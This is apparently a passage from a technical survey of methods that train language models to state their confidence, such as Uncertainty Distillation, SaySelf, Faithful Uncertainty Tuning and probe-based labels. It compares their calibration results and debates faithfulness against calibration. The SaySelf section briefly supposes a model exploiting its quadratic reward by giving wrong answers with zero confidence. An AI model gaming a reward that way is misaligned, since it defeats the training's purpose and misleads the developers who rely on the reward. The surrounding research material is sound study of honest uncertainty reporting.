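*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses all the steps above, including the optional correction. The main experiments used two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and two multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and SocialIQA, which asks about social situations. An earlier version of the paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop as *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences*.

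Each test used 20,000 questions with 100 sampled answers per question, or two million answers per model. Grouping the answers was easy because they were multiple-choice. The model was prompted to put its final answer between tags, and a script extracted it and standardized the punctuation and capitalization. Most of the computation went into sampling, which took 350 hours on A100 GPUs for SocialIQA. Fine-tuning a model took three hours on two A100s.

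Next, they compared the frequencies with the answer key. If A is correct in our example, the question contributes three observations: an answer with frequency 0.6 that was right, one with 0.3 that was wrong and one with 0.1 that was wrong. Isotonic regression on all such observations then gives $c(f)$, the estimated chance that an answer with frequency $f$ is correct. Suppose this comes out as 75% for a frequency of 0.6, 15% for 0.3 and 4% for 0.1. These are corrected targets, and Hager and colleagues sorted them into five equal bins from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". The possible training examples would then be:

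- A (with high confidence)
- B (with very low confidence)
- C (with very low confidence)

If the sampled answers came with reasoning, each example also included a randomly chosen piece of reasoning that had led to that answer.

The labels depend only on how often the model gives each answer, so they would be the same if B were correct. The model would then learn to express high confidence in A, a wrong answer. This is intentional, since at 75% accuracy a quarter of the answers in that group should be wrong. The method works only if the training data include some of those wrong answers.

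Correct answers always went into the training set, and a setting controlled how many wrong answers were added. Hager and colleagues tested this on two small models from Google's T5 family. They had instruction-tuned one, Instruct-T5, themselves to ensure it hadn't seen the tasks before. The other, FLAN-T5, had already trained on some of the same questions.

| Wrong answers allowed per question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
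| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct-T5, AUROC | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.757 |
| Instruct-T5, accuracy | 52.9% | 48.6% | 44.9% | 44.7% |
| FLAN-T5, AUROC | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| FLAN-T5, accuracy | 60.9% | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.1% |

Instruct-T5's AUROC rose by 0.034, but its accuracy fell by about eight points, which seems a bad trade for most uses. FLAN-T5 changed little. Hager and colleagues recommend including few wrong answers, partly because each one lengthens training. In their main experiments, they allowed at most one per question.

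Training only on correct answers still worked fairly well, because the model may give a correct answer in only a few of its samples. A rare correct answer enters the training set with "very low confidence", so the set still includes examples of doubt.

The correction step made a large difference in one case, raising Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA from 0.680 to 0.784. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two frequencies, so the corrected labels can't rank answers better than the raw ones, and the gain probably comes from the bins instead. If most answers have a raw frequency above 0.8, nearly all of them get "very high confidence", whereas the correction can spread them over several bins and give the model more to learn from. The correction made no difference for Instruct-T5, whose frequencies already matched its accuracy, and slightly reduced FLAN-T5's AUROC, from 0.883 to 0.873.

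Hager and colleagues didn't calculate an ECE because their five phrases have no obvious numerical values. Instead, they measured AUROC, on which the method outperformed the other methods in all four main comparisons, and plotted the accuracy in each bin.

### SaySelf: reasons for doubt and a reward for honesty

A year earlier, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had used a more elaborate method in *SaySelf*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B to answer a question, explain in words why the answer might be wrong, and then rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They used 90,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, and sampled 100 responses to each at a temperature of 1.2. They then grouped the responses by similarity, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers that a program can compare.

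They kept only a correct response for each question. If $S_c$ is the size of its group, the label is

$$c = \text{round}\left(10 \times \frac{S_c}{N}\right)$$

so a correct answer that accounts for 30 of the 100 samples gets a confidence of 3. For a correct answer, the agreement rate and the share of correct samples are the same number, provided that the grouping puts all the correct responses together. Xu and colleagues dropped questions with no correct response, to avoid teaching errors. This also removed the questions on which the model most needed to express doubt.

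GPT-4 received one response from each group and wrote the reasons by summarizing the inconsistencies between them in the first person. Mistral was then trained on the answer, the reason and the confidence, with the loss computed on all three. In one example, the trained model explained that the Howard Centre was probably in Letchworth, founded in 1903, but might be in Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920.

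Xu and colleagues expected this training to leave the confidence levels too uniform, so they added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a formula scores them against the answer key, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. With the confidence $c$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $I$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

$$R = 1 - 2(I - c)^2$$

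If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 - 2\left[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\right]$$

which is highest at $c = p$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler reward of $+c$ for a right answer and $-c$ for a wrong one. Its expected value is $c(2p-1)$, so the best strategy is to state full confidence whenever $p$ is above one half and none whenever it is below.

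However, the quadratic reward gives a wrong answer with zero confidence the same maximum reward as a right answer with full confidence. In principle, the model could exploit this by giving obviously wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them. There is no sign that this happened. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on three of the six question sets and lowered it on the other three.

The calibration results are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues report an ECE, but their formula averages the gap between confidence and outcome over individual answers, without binning them, so the perfectly calibrated constant model from the first section would score 0.42 instead of 0. The scores can still be compared with each other. Averaged over the six question sets, the error was 0.365 after supervised training alone and 0.341 after reinforcement learning. With the simpler reward it was 0.415,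 and on four of the six sets it was within 0.02 of the score for always stating full confidence.

Leaving out the written reasons raised the average error to 0.403, so the reasons seem to have helped, although most of the difference came from two question sets. GPT-4 also rated how well the reasons matched the variation among sampled responses. On HotpotQA, the trained model averaged 8.3 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for an untrained model asked to explain its confidence. GPT-4's ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.89), but GPT-4 had also written the reasons used in training, which might have given the trained model an advantage.

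### How a filter removed the doubt

Xu and colleagues trained only on correct answers, but their data still included some low confidence labels. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* used a slightly different filter that left almost no low labels. In that paper, Jon-Paul Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions at temperature 0.7 and set each question's label by how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The reply in each training example was the most common answer followed by this label.

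The preregistered plan was to train only on questions whose modal answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions. Before filtering, all ten of Gemma's samples were correct on 963 questions and none were correct on 729, with only 308 questions in between. The filter kept all 963 and removed all 729, so at least 87% of the remaining labels were 95%. Gemma more or less learned to write "95%" whatever the question, since that matches most of the labels.

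The result met the plan's criterion for stopping. Cacioli then ran an unplanned experiment, removing the filter and training on all 2,000 questions with the same settings. The table shows the results on 1,000 other trivia questions.

| | Before training | With the filter | Without the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
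| Replies at near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

Without the filter, the stated confidence identified errors better than the uncertainty in the model's first answer token, which had an AUROC of 0.701. The stated confidence did worse than a probe on the original model's activations, which reached 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle layer.

Chaudhry and colleagues earlier found that filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference. They limited the number of examples at each confidence level, which would have kept high labels from far outnumbering low ones. Their labels also came from self-evaluation, so a correct answer could have a low confidence label. It is probably worth checking the labels that remain after filtering, since filtering does no harm if enough low ones remain.

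The retrained Gemma stated only two confidence levels, 5% on 494 questions and 95% on 498. About 85% of its training labels were at those two extremes, and the standard loss does not reward a value between them. Its answers were correct 22.3% of the time at 5% confidence and 77.1% of the time at 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Replacing "5%" with "22%" and "95%" with "77%" would remove nearly all of that error without changing the AUROC.

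To check that the labels were responsible for the improvement, Cacioli trained another copy of Gemma on the same questions and answers but shuffled the labels randomly among them. The format and the mix of percentages stayed the same, but the percentage after an answer was unrelated to how often the model got that question right. If practice with the format were enough, the shuffled copy should have improved too, but its AUROC was 0.501, which is chance level. Both copies reached about the same final training loss, so the shuffled one had apparently memorized its labels equally well, but those labels gave it nothing to apply to new questions.

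The 7.5-point loss of accuracy seems more likely to come from the fine-tuning itself than from wrong answers in the training data, since accuracy fell by 7.6 points even when the filter had removed those answers. Because the model's answers changed, the AUROC gain doesn't come purely from better reporting of confidence. Cacioli suggests training the model to repeat its original answer word for word and add only a confidence, which would separate the effect of better reporting from that of changed answers.

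On MMLU, which wasn't part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. Much of the accuracy gain may have come from the trained model's new, more concise answer format, since 2,000 trivia questions are unlikely to have taught it that much about 57 subjects. The shuffled copy's accuracy stayed at 56.1%, but the comparison is weak because Cacioli's program could extract an answer from only 66 of its 498 replies.

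### What the Gemma labels measured

Despite its title, the study bases its labels on how many of Gemma's sampled answers are correct, not on how often they agree. If Gemma gives the same wrong answer ten times, its agreement rate is 100% but its label is 5%. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to predict its own accuracy from labels made with an answer key, but not that agreement alone would have produced the same result.

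The study's benchmark figure has the same problem. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the self-consistency of ten samples and describes the trained model's 0.774 as a loss of about 22.5%. But the 0.999 comes from counting correct samples, so it measures how well ten answers already marked right or wrong predict whether one more answer from the same model is right. This prediction is close to circular because Gemma usually got either all ten right or none.

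Without an answer key, one can only count how many samples agree. In Zollo and colleagues' experiments, on other models and questions, that count had an AUROC of 0.836 with 100 samples. If the count would have done about as well on Gemma, the trained model came much closer to matching it than the study's own comparison suggests.

The follow-up study, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), replaced sample counts with labels from a probe on each model's activations. The probe provides values across the whole range, while the sample counts gave mostly 5% and 95%.

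## Should the model report its agreement rate or its chance of being right?

Suppose a model gives the same answer to a question in nine samples out of ten, but only 60% of the answers it repeats that often are right. Whoever prepares the training labels has to choose which number the model should learn to state. Raw targets, which are the agreement rates themselves, would teach it to state 90% confidence, which is faithful to its consistency, while corrected targets would teach it to state 60%, which is calibrated.

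The choice matters to anyone who reads the number as a probability. The expected Brier score for stating 90% is

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.4 \times (0 - 0.9)^2 = 0.33$$

which is worse than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. Stating 60% would score 0.24.

Real gaps can be larger than this. Steyvers and colleagues give the example of MMLU-Pro, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, where 80% agreement might correspond to 35% accuracy.

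### How to score faithfulness

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a score that much of the later work has adopted. They split a reply into its separate claims and compare two numbers for each claim $A$. The decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only from how the reply words it. The confidence, $\text{conf}(A)$, is the share of newly sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. For a reply with $n$ claims, the faithfulness is

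$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

In the earlier question, six samples gave A, three gave B and one gave C. The confidence in A is 0.6, assuming that the three answers contradict each other. If the model replies "It's A" without hedging, the decisiveness is 1 and the faithfulness is 0.6. If it replies "It's probably A" and a reader takes that to mean 70%, the faithfulness is 0.9. Needless hedging also lowers faithfulness. A model that gave A in every sample but said "probably A" would score 0.7.

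Yona and colleagues measure confidence by counting contradictions, so that a model is still rated as confident if its answers differ only in detail. Google's Gemini Ultra judged how decisive each reply was and whether it contradicted any of 20 further samples. On 100 examples, these confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

A simple average of $F$ over many questions would favor models that are rarely uncertain. A model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence, for example 0.8. To avoid this, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results, giving each bin equal weight. They call this the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. Researchers still use it, for example in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably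 Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026).

The score has a weakness that affects how to read the results below. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose decisiveness has nothing to do with its confidence. This is right for a model that always sounds certain, but not for every such model. If a model expresses the same decisiveness $d$ in every reply, its score is

$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

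This equals 0.5 when $d = 1$ but 0.75 when $d = 0.5$. So a model that stated 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.75, even though the user couldn't use those statements to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. When asked plainly, none of the models hedged, and the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Asking for precise hedges helped Gemini Ultra most, raising its PopQA score to 0.70, which is still below the score for stating 50% confidence in every answer. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's PopQA score from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53. The hedges correlated only weakly with the models' confidence.

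### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Since prompting achieved so little, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge instead. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, requires no answer key. It makes each training reply in five steps:

1. Sample a reply from the model's full distribution, without any setting that favors likely answers.
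2. Split the reply into claims. (The researchers skipped this step because at least 98% of the replies contained only one.)
3. Compute the share of the other sampled replies that don't contradict the claim.
4. Choose the hedge that matches this share, from a scale based on studies of how people interpret probability words.
5. Rewrite the reply to include the hedge.

They did this for ten samples on each of 5,654 PopQA questions. They also used the same ten samples for the comparison in step 3, but left each reply out of its own comparison because it would always agree with itself. In the ten-sample example, the training replies would be as follows.

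| Answer | Other samples that agree | Hedge | Replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 of 9 (56%) | Likely | 6 |
| B | 2 of 9 (22%) | Unlikely | 3 |
| C | 0 of 9 | Impossible | 1 |

Eikema and colleagues tried two ways of adding the hedge. In one, a second model, Mistral 12B, inserted it into the sentence, as in "It is likely that A directed the film." In the other, a template added a short sentence such as "It is likely." after the original reply. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training each model took about 2.5 hours on one H100 GPU.

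### Why the answers should stay the same

The purpose of training on every sample is to change how the model expresses its answers without changing which answers it gives. Let $Y$ be a random reply from the original model, $f(Y)$ the same reply with its hedge, and $n(\cdot)$ a function that strips any hedge and returns the bare claim. Adding a hedge doesn't change the claim, so $n(f(y)) = n(y)$ for every reply $y$. It follows that, for every answer $a$,

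$$P\bigl(n(f(Y)) = a\bigr) = P\bigl(n(Y) = a\bigr)$$

In the example, the answer is A in six of the ten training replies, both before and after the hedges are added. A model that matched its training data perfectly would still answer A 60% of the time, but with "likely" attached.

The argument applies to the training data, which a real model matches only approximately. Eikema and colleagues also balanced the data across ten levels of confidence. This balancing probably kept some answers to a question more often than others, and if so, the equation no longer holds exactly.

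The researchers therefore measured how much training changed the model's answers. For each PopQA question, they drew 20 replies from the original OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 20 from the trained version. A language model grouped the replies by meaning, and the researchers computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares. If the shares moved from 60–30–10 to 70–20–10, for example, the distance would be 0.1. Two batches of replies from the same model also differ by chance, and training added little to that difference. When the hedge came at the end of the reply, training changed the answers less than changing the original model's prompt did. The measurement is rough because the language model's groups matched human ones only moderately on ten questions, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.48 (0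 for chance, 1 for a perfect match).

### What the training achieved

The table shows the cMFG scores on 932 other PopQA questions, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Untrained, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

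Although the 13B model trained only on PopQA, it also improved on two other question sets. With the hedge inside the sentence, its score rose from 0.53 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and from 0.53 to 0.77 on TriviaQA. Other variations made little difference. A different set of hedges gave 0.80 on PopQA, and scoring random samples instead of the model's most likely replies gave 0.76.

These are large gains over the untrained models, but 0.78 is barely above the 0.75 a model would get by calling every answer a coin flip. Still, the trained model's hedging does seem to follow its agreement rate. On PopQA, it called 34% of its answers "impossible" and 20% "almost impossible", and it spread the rest over the other seven levels. Assigning the same mix of hedges at random would score only about 0.63, taking each hedge as the midpoint of its range. But the average gap between decisiveness and confidence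 across the ten bins is still 0.22.

Eikema and colleagues also trained a version of the model with an added numerical output that predicted the agreement rate directly. It scored slightly higher, at 0.81 on PopQA and 0.78 on the other two sets, which suggests that stating confidence in words lowers the score only a little. But the numerical version never predicted an agreement rate above 80%, and it did worst on answers of medium confidence.

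Accuracy fell slightly, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points for the 13B model, depending on the question set and the position of the hedge. The largest drop was on Natural Questions, from 44.7% to 41.1%. The untrained model scored 48.0% on those questions when asked to hedge, about seven points higher than the trained model. The scoring was also lenient, because a reply counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere, even if it called that answer impossible.

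### "It is unlikely that X directed the film"

When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained 13B model generated the answer "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Another sample used "almost impossible" to describe the chance that Roger Michell had directed the film. These answers are strange because a person with only a weak guess would say "I don't know, maybe Bryan Elsley". Each answer instead names one candidate and, read literally, means that he probably did not direct the film.

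Such replies are common, since more than half of the model's PopQA answers had one of the two lowest hedges. The method teaches the model to give them because, on hard questions, most sampled answers agree with few of the others, and the scale maps low agreement to "unlikely" or "impossible". The cMFG score can't reveal the problem because it counts a claim with 25% agreement and the hedge "unlikely" as almost perfectly faithful.

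The trained model also made ordinary errors. When the hedge was inside the sentence, 94 of its 932 replies were less faithful than the untrained model's. The largest drops came when it added doubt to answers it would almost always repeat. Among the 50 replies that scored below 0.5 for faithfulness, "very likely" and "certain" appeared about twice as often as usual, so some answers still sounded much too sure. When the hedge was at the end, 196 replies scored below 0.5, and 72% of those used one of the two lowest hedges.

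Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, object that simple sentence templates make text repetitive and unnatural and limit how well the training generalizes. They first train a model to give a numerical confidence for each sentence. Another model then rewrites the reply with hedges that suit the number, the topic and the reader. Human evaluators preferred the result to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average. Because the two steps are separate, a developer can also change the wording without repeating the expensive training.

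### What happens when the labels are corrected

Steyvers and colleagues compared raw and corrected targets by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same kind of data. The label was the agreement rate $s$ in one run and $a(s)$ in the other, where $a(s)$ is the share of modal answers with agreement rate $s$ that were correct. The table compares both trained models with the agreement rate computed from ten samples on the same test questions.

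| | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE of the agreement rate | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| ECE after training on raw targets | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| ECE after training on corrected targets | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| AUROC of the agreement rate | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| AUROC after training on raw targets | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| AUROC after training on corrected targets | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

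The correction cut the ECE sharply on all three sets, including from 0.37 to 0.04 on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. It left the AUROC about the same. Over all the comparisons, including models trained on the three sets together, the AUROC changed by −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.01).

AUROC depends only on ranking, which the correction preserves as long as accuracy rises with agreement. An 80% label might become 35%, but it would still be higher than the label that was 70%. ECE, however, depends on the numbers themselves. GPT-4.1-mini's agreement rates were far higher than its accuracy, so a model that learned to reproduce them became overconfident.

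Correction probably raised the AUROC for Hager and colleagues because their labels had crowded into one phrase. Steyvers and colleagues used two-decimal labels, which avoid this crowding. They also added random noise of up to five percentage points to each corrected label, which barely changed the ECE or the AUROC but made the model's reports finer. After training on TriviaQA, the model used 81 different confidence values with the noise and 12 without it.

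Correction would probably help less on an ordinary mix of questions. Steyvers and colleagues had removed many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, so that high labels wouldn't dominate. On the full TriviaQA set, the agreement rate was already close to calibrated, with an ECE of 0.08. The removal doubled its ECE to 0.16 and lowered accuracy from 84% to 56%. On MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, the agreement rate was poorly calibrated even before the removal, with ECEs of 0.29 and 0.27.

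### How miscalibrated a faithful model can be

The inequality from Zollo and colleagues that ended the discussion of their two-answer method makes the relation between the two aims exact. It says that a model's miscalibration is at most its error in predicting agreement plus the gap between agreement and correctness. To derive it, take the answers with reported confidence $C$, and add and subtract their average agreement rate $S$ in the difference between the outcome $Z$ and $C$:

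$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr) + \mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]$$

The bound follows because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Averaging over all the answers gives the same bound for a whole test set.

If the model states 90% confidence for the answers with 90% agreement and 60% accuracy, it predicts agreement with no error but is miscalibrated by the gap of 0.3. In general, once a model reports its agreement rate perfectly, its miscalibration equals the gap between agreement and correctness, and further training on raw targets cannot reduce it.

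If the model states 60%, the error in predicting agreement is +0.3 and the gap is −0.3. These cancel, so the model is perfectly calibrated, even though the inequality allows a miscalibration of up to 0.6. Corrected targets produce this cancellation by teaching the model to misreport its agreement by exactly the amount that offsets the gap.

The gap between the agreement rate and the chance of being right varies widely across datasets. For the five Qwen3 models that Zollo and colleagues tested, agreement among 100 samples had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.04 on GSM8K, a math dataset, but 0.12 and 0.20 on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, which contain factual questions. Using correct answers instead of agreement therefore helped more on factual questions. Across all their models, it lowered the ECE of the two-answer method with a learned score from 0.119 to 0.064 on question answering,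 but only from 0.046 to 0.038 on math.

The gap can also vary within a subject. On GSM8K, agreement was nearly calibrated for the Qwen3 models but had an ECE of 0.27 for GPT-4.1-mini. Zollo and colleagues told their models to reason step by step, and the five Qwen3 models got 81–95% of the problems right. Steyvers and colleagues asked directly for an answer, and GPT-4.1-mini got 46% right. So a correction worked out for one model and prompt may be badly wrong for another, even on the same questions. Raw targets avoid this risk because they don't depend on accuracy.

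### Which report is honest?

Yona and colleagues argued in 2024 that calibration can make a model less truthful about itself. They imagine a model that has learned a false claim from conspiracy videos and repeats it every time. To be calibrated, it might have to say "I think so, but I'm really not sure", even though its behavior shows no doubt. On this view, the model is being honest when it states the claim confidently, and the problem is what it has learned.

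Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) develop this idea in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A faithful "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They call a confident error of this kind an "honest mistake" that only more knowledge can fix. They argue that faithfulness is achievable in principle because it depends only on the model's internal state, whereas calibration requires some idea of which answers are true, which a model may lack.

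Eikema and colleagues add that each stage of training should have a separate purpose. Earlier training should make the model's beliefs accurate, and their method should only teach the model to express them. Correcting the stated confidence with an answer key combines these purposes and could hide what the model originally believed. They accept that calibrated reports are valuable when someone needs to estimate a risk, and that a faithful model can still mislead people by being confidently wrong.

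That last problem seems more serious than defenders of faithfulness acknowledge. People who read "90% confident" are likely to think that the answer has a 90% chance of being right, not that the model would repeat it nine times out of ten. The faithfulness score is itself based on this reading, since it defines decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true. So a perfectly faithful reply at 90% agreement leads the reader to expect 90% accuracy, even if such answers are right only 60% of the time.

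Correcting for one's own record isn't obviously dishonest either. A witness who learns that only 60% of her vivid memories are accurate can truthfully say she is 60% sure of a vivid memory. The conspiracy example feels different because the model's wording has changed but its belief hasn't. Whether a trained model's correction is more like the witness's depends partly on whether its reports are introspective at all.

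Another argument for faithfulness is that a faithful hedge has to fit each answer, whereas a model can be calibrated even if it always states the same number. This is a good reason not to judge models by calibration alone, but it isn't an argument against corrected targets, which also vary from question to question. The AUROC results above show that corrected targets separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as raw targets do.

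In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to discard 52% of its correct ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would lose about 28% of them. This is a strong reason to hedge doubtful answers rather than withhold them, but it applies equally to hedges that report the agreement rate and hedges that report the chance of being right.

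It is also unclear whether the agreement rate reflects what a model "really" believes. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three ways to estimate a reasoning model's internal confidence, including agreement between samples. QwQ-32B looked slightly more faithful when confidence was estimated by agreement, but DeepSeek-R1-8B looked more faithful under the other two estimates. An accurately reported agreement rate therefore describes one measurable tendency of the model, and other measures of its confidence may give different results.

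The calibrated number therefore seems more useful to a user deciding whether to rely on an answer, provided that someone has checked enough similar answers to work out the correction. Without an answer key, the agreement rate may be the best label available, but it would be safer for the model to call it consistency than confidence.

Some researchers try to get both. Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning with separate rewards for faithfulness, calibration, correct answers and proper formatting. The model also has to predict how many of its confidence scores are faithful. If its prediction is $\hat{F}$ and the true share is $F$, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by

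$$1 + \bigl(1 - (\hat{F} - F)^2\bigr)$$

for replies that are more faithful than average. A reply whose faithfulness the model predicted perfectly thus counts twice as much as it otherwise would. The method improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning while preserving accuracy and calibration.

If agreement is 90% and accuracy is 60%, no single number can earn the full reward for both faithfulness and calibration, and the number the model learns to state depends on how heavily the developer weights each. The model could instead state both numbers, for example "I'd give this answer nine times out of ten, and about 60% of such answers are right." Only the second number requires an answer key.

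## Does consistency make better training labels than the alternatives?

A developer without an answer key has few options besides the agreement rate. A developer with a key can teach a model to state its confidence in several other ways, though some also require fresh samples throughout training or access to the model's activations. The table compares these requirements.

| Source of the training signal | Answer key | Activations | When the model is sampled |
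| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | No | No | Before training |
| Corrected agreement rate | Yes | No | Before training |
| Empirical accuracy | Yes | No | Before training |
| Probe score | Yes, to train the probe | Yes | Before training |
| Brier score used as the loss | Yes | No | Once per question |
| Reward for calibration | Yes | No | Throughout training |

### How Uncertainty Distillation performed

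Hager and colleagues' method, Uncertainty Distillation, uses corrected agreement rates. They compared their trained models with five other sources of confidence. The first is prompting the untrained model for its confidence. The second, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the probability of "true". The third, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", uses a separate network to predict uncertainty from the model's activations. The fourth is the average probability of the answer's tokens, recalibrated on known answers. The fifth, semantic clustering, groups 20 sampled answers by meaning. The table shows each method's AUROC, followed by accuracy.

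| | Llama 3B, MMLU | Ministral 8B, MMLU | Llama 3B, SocialIQA | Ministral 8B, SocialIQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty Distillation | 0.743 | 0.693 | 0.784 | 0.632 |
| Semantic clustering | 0.646 | 0.667 | 0.601 | 0.603 |
| P(IK) | 0.669 | 0.555 | 0.595 | 0.587 |
| Token probabilities | 0.644 | 0.627 | 0.531 | 0.600 |
| P(True) | 0.550 | 0.471 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Prompting | 0.548 | 0.587 | 0.545 | 0.539 |
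| Accuracy, Uncertainty Distillation | 53.2% | 60.1% | 65.3% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy, prompting | 61.3% | 63.7% | 68.5% | 72.1% |

The trained models beat clustering by 0.10 to 0.18 on Llama and by about 0.03 on Ministral, even though they needed only one reply and their labels came from the same kind of measurement. This is probably because clustering is applied to one question at a time, while a model trained on labels for thousands of questions can learn which kinds of answers it tends to get right.

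AUROC can rise even as the answers get worse, and the trained Llama's accuracy on MMLU was eight points lower than with prompting. The higher AUROC may still be worth the lower accuracy for a user who accepts only the most confident answers. On MMLU, 75.9% of the trained Llama's most confident answers were right, compared with 72.7% for clustering and 64.7% for prompting. On Ministral, however, clustering did better, with 82.1% right compared with 76.6% for the trained model.

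These methods differ in much more than their labels, so the results don't reveal whether agreement was a good choice of label.

### Changing only the label

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared confidence labels by fine-tuning two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B, on the same kind of data with different labels.

They first sampled 20 replies to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions at a temperature of 1.5. Each reply contained reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. They then overwrote the confidence, including any mention of it in the reasoning, with one of three labels:

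- the agreement rate of the reply's answer
- the share of the question's 20 answers that were correct (its empirical accuracy)
- a probe's estimate of the chance that the reply was correct

For example, when asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, Qwen answered "York" instead of Glasgow and stated 85% confidence. The probe's estimate was 66.5%, so both mentions of 85 in its response became 66.

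Another model, Gemma 4 31B, then checked whether the wording of each reply still fit its new number. Xi and colleagues kept at most one reply per question and used 10,000 of them to fine-tune the base version of each model, which hadn't yet had instruction or reasoning training.

The probe was a logistic regression. If $h$ is the list of activations at the last token before the answer, the estimate is

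$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted to predict whether a reply is correct. Xi and colleagues fitted them on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with known answers. On Qwen, the best activations came from a layer about 60% of the way through the network. There the probe had an ECE of 0.015 on new TriviaQA questions, against 0.178 for the confidence Qwen stated.

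The next table gives the ECE of each fine-tuned model's stated confidence. The "unfamiliar" columns show averages over EntityQuestions, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which weren't used in training.

| Label | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, unfamiliar | Ministral, TriviaQA | Ministral, unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.247 | 0.634 |
| Agreement rate | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.052 | 0.169 |
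| Empirical accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.123 | 0.251 |
| Probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.029 | 0.140 |
| Probe score, averaged per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.031 | 0.089 |

All the labels improved calibration a great deal. When Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on replies with their original confidence, its ECE on the unfamiliar sets stayed at 0.522, so the improvement came from the new confidence values rather than the extra training. None of the labels reduced accuracy, which rose by about two points on Qwen, apparently because the base version recalls facts slightly better.

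Agreement labels did surprisingly well against empirical accuracy, which is measured by checking 20 answers per question against a key. They were better calibrated in three of the four comparisons, and the 0.009 difference in the fourth is within the margin of error. Empirical accuracy ranked answers slightly better on Ministral, with an AUROC of 0.734 against 0.722 on the unfamiliar sets, but using a key brought little overall benefit over counting how many answers agreed.

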